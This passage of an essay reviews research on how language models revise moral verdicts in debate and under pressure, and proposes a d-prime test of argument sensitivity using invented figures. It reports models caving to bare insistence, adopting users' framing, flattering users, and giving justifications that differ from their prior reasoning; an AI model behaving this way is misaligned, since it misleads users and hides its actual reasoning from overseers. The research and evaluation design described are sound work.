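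Sachdeva and van Nuenen also used another model to list the values that each explanation appealed to. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first and later agreed, the overlap between their values rose from 0.27 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a rise from 0.23 to 0.27 when they never agreed. GPT-4.1 often appealed to personal autonomy, and those appeals may have led Gemini to change its verdict. But the overlap could also have risen if Gemini adopted GPT-4.1's verdict for some other reason and then reused its explanation, which would be post hoc reasoning of the kind Haidt describes.

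On the same dilemmas, all three models also changed their verdicts more often when the instructions made consensus as important as correctness. The share of debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini that ended without agreement fell from 17% to 7%.

Being placed in a debate changed Gemini's verdicts even before it had read anyone else's opinion. It blamed only the other party in about 27% of cases when it judged the posts alone, but in about 51% in the first round of simultaneous debates. GPT-4.1 and Claude changed much less. A researcher who compared the verdicts Gemini gave alone with those it gave after a debate could easily attribute to the discussion a change that came before it.

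### Changes of answer without an argument

A revision rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model changed its verdict because of the reasons it was given, or even whether it was deferring to others. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested Llama 3.1 8B, it changed its verdict more often than any other model, in as many as 45% of debates, yet it failed to reach agreement in 28% to 31%. It seems to have been unstable more than persuaded or deferential.

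In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of instability with multiple-choice questions that have known answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered each question independently. When they disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions.

| What the copy saw before answering again | How often it changed its answer |
|---|---|
| No other copy's answer | 37% |
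| The other copies' answers | 47% |
| The other copies' answers and reasoning | 51% |

The copies changed more than a third of their answers even when no other copy had offered a different one. When they saw the other copies' answers without reasons, they switched to another copy's answer in 29% of the cases where they had kept their own after reconsidering.

In 487 of the 5,200 cases, a copy kept its answer under the first two conditions but adopted another copy's when it could also read the reasoning. These changes are the most likely to reflect the arguments, but only 30% of them were from a wrong answer to the right one, while 34% were from the right answer to a wrong one and the rest were from one wrong answer to another. Across all the questions, including those with no initial disagreement, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time both after the copies had read one another's reasoning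 and after they had only reconsidered their own answers.

The 37% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary questions, because it covers only questions on which copies of GPT-4o had disagreed. The rate also ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. But neither of the group studies on moral judgment had a lone model reconsider its verdict for comparison. Models may well change their answers as often on contested moral cases as on hard exam questions, so some of the changes in those studies may have had nothing to do with the other models.

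### Newer models

Newer models have replaced those used in both studies of moral groups, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen acknowledge that the models they used are outdated. No one seems to have directly replicated either study on models released in 2026.

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, the closest work on newer models, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 alongside the older GPT-4.1. They took 710 quarrels from the same Reddit forum, again choosing ones on which people disagreed, and broke each story into short factual statements. Copies of the same model each received some of the facts and a side to start on, then discussed for three rounds whether the story's author was wrong. After each round, another model checked which facts the copies still mentioned.

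As the groups moved toward agreement, they mentioned fewer and fewer facts. A fact counted as important if leaving it out could change the verdict or how someone understood the case. When every copy could read every other copy's answers, the GPT-4.1 groups mentioned 47% of the important facts after three rounds, compared with 77% for Gemini 3 and 78% for Qwen 3.5. On a separate set of news topics, GPT-4.1 lost 68% of the important facts in discussion but only 19% when the copies wrote three rounds of answers without reading one another's, so most of the loss came from the interaction.

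A fact may still affect a copy's judgment after the copy stops mentioning it. People also stop repeating points that everyone has accepted. But the groups tended to keep general statements and drop specific ones, and specific details can matter a great deal in a moral case. If Ruth's family agreed that "his happiness comes first" and stopped mentioning that he is alone from Monday to Friday, they would lose the fact that made her friend's objection a good one.

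Although the copies began with different facts and assigned opinions, the majority's final verdict matched the same model's direct answer in 66% to 76% of the moral cases. With two possible verdicts, we would expect a match about half the time by chance, and more often if the model usually favours one of them. The discussions changed some verdicts, but groups tended to return to the model's direct answer. The copies were also assigned their opinions, as a devil's advocate is, so the discussions didn't fully test what happens when models with settled opinions of their own disagree.

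Wan and colleagues also tested groups on clear cases, in which people largely agreed on the verdict and a lone model with the full story had got it right. Groups got 19.2% of these wrong. This is some evidence that discussion can do harm, but the groups were at a disadvantage because each copy of the model began with only part of the story. The test also left out every case that the lone model had got wrong, so the groups could not correct its mistakes.

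## Should an AI's moral updating be judged alone or in dialogue?

Suppose Ruth asks two language models whether it would be wrong to move her father into a care home, and both answer yes. She then mentions that he sees nobody from Monday to Friday. One model repeats its answer, and the other switches to no. The second model seems to have responded better, unless it would also have switched if she had just told it to think again.

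Judging a model alone means checking whether its verdicts are sound and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. Judging it in dialogue means checking whether it gives way to good objections, resists bad ones and improves the other person's thinking. An evaluator could require both. An intellectualist would probably start with the model alone, while Mercier and Sperber's theory favors dialogue. However, a standard that suits people may not suit a machine with a different history.

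### Sound and stable verdicts

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors published a roadmap in *Nature* in 2026 for testing whether language models are morally competent. They distinguish performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from competence, which is giving those answers because of the considerations that make them acceptable. Joshua May, who defended moral reasoning with Kumar, is one of the co-authors. UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, gives the example of lying to a spouse, which is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and is no better on a Monday than on a Tuesday. A competent model's judgment should take the party into account but not the day of the week. The roadmap also calls for unfamiliar cases, since the standard ones are already in models' training data, along with what philosophers said about them.

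In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how well models ignore what shouldn't affect their moral judgments. They asked four models, all since superseded, to assign blame in 2,939 quarrels from the Reddit forum they had used for their debates. They then changed how the story was told or how they worded the question.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
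|---|---|
| Nothing (the models' ordinary inconsistency) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail | 7.5% |
| A short remark about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, so the model answered freely | 55.0% |

The last three rows come from 100 stories, chosen so that GPT-4.1 had given each kind of verdict equally often. Models change their verdict least when it blames the other person, and that verdict is more common for ordinary posts than in this sample, so these rows probably overstate the usual effect. The last row also depends on sorting free answers into verdicts. Two people who did this by hand, on a sample with many hard cases, agreed on only 66% of the answers.

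Moving the instructions adds no information about the case, so changing the verdict in response is clearly a fault. Other changes are harder to classify. If the narrator admits, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way," a model has some reason to blame him more. Even point of view may be relevant, because a sensible listener is more suspicious of a story told by someone involved in the quarrel.

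In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the post so that he declared he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him, so they were not simply agreeing with him. His declaration is irrelevant to whether he should have questioned her, though one could take it as a sign of how he treats her.

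Four models built to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format of the task changed. On cases where a model rechecked its conclusion in every format, its verdicts agreed across formats only 38% of the time, compared with 76% on cases where it never rechecked. Harder cases probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) is more optimistic. It tested whether eight models could identify the morally relevant features of a situation, and found that irrelevant noise affected how many features they listed more than which ones. Perhaps models identify much the same considerations each time but weigh them differently.

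Kilov and colleagues think a test should cover five skills: noticing relevant features, weighing them, saying why each one matters, combining the reasons into a judgment, and recognizing when information is missing. The last is nearly impossible to see in a test that requires an immediate verdict. A good adviser might ask Ruth how her father spends his weekdays before saying anything about care homes. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their models no instructions, 21% of the answers withheld a verdict, compared with 2% or fewer in the two other altered formats.

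### Consistency without better judgment

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, three researchers at Google DeepMind started from the premise that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well. They trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, on 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, each with two duties that nobody could fulfil together. The model wrote eight arguments at a time from an assigned standpoint, such as utilitarianism, and then compared its own arguments in pairs. Training made it more likely to write the kind of argument it preferred. The table shows how the trained model did on other moral questions.

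| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the accepted moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was steadier and more direct, but no better at judging. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on the most readily available premise, usually the user's. If Ruth wrote that her brother was trying to get rid of their father, the model might give her a firm answer without asking whether that was true.

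After training, the model's preference between two arguments written by people depended on their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. When order didn't affect its preference, it agreed with human raters as often as before. Practice at producing arguments therefore made the model more assertive but no better at evaluating them, and worse at ignoring their order.

The experiment used one small model, trained once in each version, and the three-point drop on fables is modest. The result doesn't refute judging a model alone, because that standard requires sound verdicts as well as stable ones. But stability is much easier to measure than soundness, so developers may be tempted to treat it as a substitute. It is also easy to produce. Four worked examples in the prompt reduced the untrained model's order effects to 2.1%, and it then accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts.

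Swapping the options is an incomplete measure even of consistency. A model also contradicts itself if it tells each of two neighbours who describe the same quarrel that she is in the right. Training hardly changed how often this happened.

### Defending a verdict under questioning

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) propose judging a model by how well it can defend whatever verdict it reaches. The model first gives its verdict and reasons. A second model identifies the type of argument, using a list by the philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues, and asks the critical questions that go with that type. If a model said Ruth's father should move because he needs company, it might have to say whether he could find company where he lives now and what he would lose by moving.

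Two judges, also language models, then score the answers on whether the claims are reasonable to believe, whether they are relevant to the conclusion, and whether together they give enough reason to accept it. A utilitarian answer and a Kantian one could both score well.

Across nine models and 200 ambiguous dilemmas, 18% of the scored defences failed on at least one count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 55% of the time, Llama 3.3 51% and GPT-5.4 1%. This ranking is hard to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the questions and shared the judging with GPT-5.4. The judges agreed on 90% of the defences, but they would have agreed on about 70% if each had failed 18% of them at random.

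Models failed mostly by hedging once the questions began, and seldom contradicted themselves or abandoned their arguments. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't show whether a model was right to narrow its claim. A model that adds "unless he is already lonely at home" has improved its argument but may score lower for weakening its original position. They think concession counts as a failure only when a model is justifying itself to nobody in particular. When the model owes an explanation to a person who can accept or reject it, conceding a point may be how the two reach agreement.

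So the procedure tests only one part of dialogue, the ability of a model to defend its view. It does not test whether the model would change that view when given a good reason and keep it when given a bad one.

The study also compared the reasoning a model wrote before its verdict with the justification it then gave the reader. In every model the researchers could compare, the reasoning and the justification used different types of argument on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Appeals to consequences were about twice as common in the justifications as in the reasoning. Mercier and Sperber say much the same about people. The comparison is rough because the researchers had only a summary of the reasoning for some models.

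### What a model does for its partner's thinking

A partner in dialogue may also help by asking questions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues had 1,173 Americans discuss a public policy in groups of three. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid, police use of live facial recognition, and an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views without taking a side. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

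Groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions than groups in either of the other conditions, by about 0.3 standard deviations. A better discussion was one in which, among other things, people gave fuller reasons, treated counterarguments with respect and looked for common ground. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. Groups without opposing views showed no clear gain, though there were only 88 of them.

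Writing alone did not improve the discussions, and it left people with more extreme opinions than the video did. That fits the argumentative theory, although the effect was small and the analysis exploratory. The written questions asked people to consider how an opponent might reason, but doing so seems to need more than seven minutes, or a better prompt than a list of questions, to help. Zavala and Kuhn's students, who had to write out a whole debate, benefited more from imagining an opponent.

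There was little sign that the chatbot pushed people toward its own opinions. By the end, average views had moved in the same direction and by about the same amount in all three conditions. People who talked to the chatbot did more of their reconsidering before the discussion. However, the main measure of quality came from Gemma-4 31B, which had also served as the chatbot and may have given higher scores to contributions shaped by its own questions. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and against human ratings of 108 messages, which reduces the worry.

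Timing seems to matter as well. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine they sat on a city council. A company that had contaminated the water was offering to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay explaining their decision. Some could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the first third of the time, some for the last third, some throughout, and some never.

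The researchers measured myside bias as the difference between the number of valid arguments for and against the offer. Among people given half an hour, the average difference was 4.41 for those who never had the chatbot and 3.42 for those who had it only at the end. Both groups gave about five arguments. If every argument counted for one side or the other, people without the chatbot gave about 0.4 arguments for the side with fewer arguments, and people with late access gave about 0.9. The essays written with late access were more balanced but still very one-sided.

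People who had the chatbot from the start also scored lower for bias than those who never had it, but they gave fewer arguments, so there was less room for a difference. People with continuous access also remembered less of what they had read. When people had only ten minutes, early access helped them write better essays, but late access helped little.

These results fit a proposal by de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*. People would first work out their own case, then use a model to express it clearly, and finally have the model challenge it before they meet the group. The first stage deliberately uses myside bias. The proposal is untested as a whole. Its middle stage also includes light flattery to make people more invested in defending their positions, which could just as easily make them harder to persuade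 when they meet.

### An unequal partner

De Jong and colleagues doubt that a model should replace human opponents. A model has nothing at stake, so its arguments may feel artificial, yet people may defer to it because it seems authoritative. They cite research in which wrong explanations from an AI were often more convincing than right ones, and evidence that a smaller majority can make people conform if it includes a language model.

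May told UAB Reporter that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the Ethicist column in the New York Times. This preference may be reasonable for some questions, but it makes it harder to know why someone has changed her mind. Most people who accepted the answer to the puzzle about Linda on authority alone couldn't explain it afterwards. If Ruth gives up her objection because a model's case for the home was so well put, she may also be unable to explain why when her father asks.

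Fluency can harm people even when the model agrees with them. *Consistency Is Not Validity* cites research in which a single flattering exchange with a model made people less willing to repair a conflict. After such an exchange, Ruth might have an eloquent account of her brother's selfishness and not want to phone him.

The same model also talks to millions of people. If Ruth, her brother and her aunt each hear the same argument from it, they may treat it as three independent reasons when they talk at dinner, like Glaeser and Sunstein's Credulous Bayesians. One-sided friends do less damage because different people have different friends, whose biases partly cancel out.

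Zhi and colleagues found some evidence that individual essays lost variety. With thirty minutes instead of ten, people who began alone added about two arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while those who had the chatbot from the start added almost none. So it would be worth measuring the range of arguments across a model's users, as well as how well each of them reasons, because a model could improve every conversation a little and still leave the population with fewer ideas to argue about.

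### Why a model should meet both standards

A model judged only in dialogue might have terrible views and defend them well. Jefferson could have answered many critical questions about emancipation. The model might change its verdict if somebody raised the right objection, but many users won't raise it, because they agree with the verdict or don't know what is missing. If Ruth had asked only for help explaining to her brother why he was wrong, the quality of the model's unprompted judgment would have mattered a great deal.

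A model judged only on the answers it gives alone might be sensible on average but unable to correct its mistakes in conversation. It couldn't learn from Ruth, for example, that her father was lonely. Another model might seem stable in the test but give way as soon as a user complained, since revisions in model debates depended heavily on the format.

Henselmans and colleagues report that models can defend their moral verdicts well and still fail separate tests of whether their verdicts are coherent when they act as agents. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes tests based on coherence rather than on human answers, and describes the two approaches as complementary.

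Someone who thinks agreement is part of what makes a norm valid may object that a verdict reached alone can't be sound. A conversation with one user doesn't solve this problem, because Ruth's father and brother are not in the chat, and persuading her doesn't obtain their agreement. On that view, a model should help her prepare to talk to them, which it will do badly if it can't work out for itself what they might say.

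### A test with invented figures

A test that varies both argument quality and pressure could begin by asking each model for a verdict on several hundred dilemmas. The user would then argue for the opposite verdict, so nobody would need to know which verdict was right. Suppose two models gave these results, which are invented.

| What the user sends | Model A changes its verdict | Model B changes its verdict |
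|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 15% | 4% |
| Bare insistence, with no argument | 45% | 6% |
| A weak argument | 50% | 8% |
| A strong argument | 60% | 40% |
| A weak argument, with insistence | 70% | 10% |
| A strong argument, with insistence | 78% | 42% |

Model A changes its position almost as often after weak arguments as after strong ones. Model B changes its position less, but is better at distinguishing strong arguments from weak ones. An experimenter who used only strong arguments would think A responded better to arguments, because it changes its position more often.

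Psychologists measure this kind of discrimination with a statistic called d-prime (*d*′). Imagine that each argument makes an impression on the model, and that it changes its verdict when the impression is strong enough to pass a threshold. Impressions vary, so some weak arguments pass and some strong ones don't. If the impressions from weak arguments form one bell curve and those from strong arguments form another of the same width, *d*′ is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. The formula is

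*d*′ = *z*(share changed after strong arguments) − *z*(share changed after weak arguments).

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A share of 50% is at 0, 60% is at 0.253, 40% is at −0.253 and 8% is at −1.405. So for model A, *d*′ is 0.253 − 0, or about 0.25. For model B it is −0.253 + 1.405, or about 1.15. A model that could not tell the two kinds of argument apart would score 0.

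Subtracting the percentages would also put B ahead here, by 32 points to 10, but the result depends on readiness to change as well as discrimination. A model that discriminates as well as B but has a higher threshold for changing might change after 18% of strong arguments and 2% of weak ones. Its gap would be only 16 points, even though its *d*′ would be about the same as B's.

The rows with insistence show why the distinction is useful. Insistence makes Model A change its judgment much more often, but A's *d*′ stays at about 0.25 (0.772 − 0.524). The pressure has lowered A's threshold for changing without affecting how well it tells good arguments from bad. Insistence has little effect on Model B.

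A changes its view nearly as often after bare insistence as after a weak argument, which suggests that A mostly responds to being contradicted. Going by the first row, about a third of the changes after bare insistence would have happened anyway.

The statistic can't show how often a model should change its mind. Model B keeps its verdict after 60% of strong arguments, which may be stubbornness, or the arguments for its verdict may have been even stronger. The experiment also needs many dilemmas, because with only 100 arguments of each kind, the gap between 60% and 50% could easily be due to chance.

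### Who decides which arguments are strong

If the experimenters rate the arguments themselves, a high *d*′ may only mean that the model shares their moral views. The same problem arises if another model rates them, particularly one trained on similar text.

Asking many people is better, but popular arguments aren't always good ones. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, the model's preferences matched the crowd's more than 90% of the time when the crowd strongly preferred one argument, but only 55% when the crowd was nearly split. So a test that used only arguments with clear ratings would at least be repeatable. Experts are not obviously better, since the three whose ratings the study used agreed only moderately with one another.

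Raters could apply Henselmans and colleagues' criteria. People who disagree about care homes can often agree that a claim is true and relevant, but they will find it harder to agree that it is a sufficient reason, because that is often what they disagree about.

It would be fairer to count an argument as strong only if people who reject its conclusion also rate it highly. The friend's remark about Monday to Friday would pass, since Ruth saw its force while she still opposed the move. This method favours arguments from common ground, and its results depend on who does the rating. A panel of Virginia planters would have rejected some excellent arguments, so the raters need to include the people affected by the question.

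An experimenter could then make the weak arguments by altering the strong ones. For example, the altered version might keep the conclusion, length and tone of the friend's remark but replace its fact with one about a stranger who died alone last winter. Ruth and her brother could agree that this version is weaker even if they disagreed about the care home. The comparison would test only whether a model can recognize a spoiled argument, which is easier than weighing two good ones. But a model that failed this test should not be trusted to change Ruth's mind or revise its own views.
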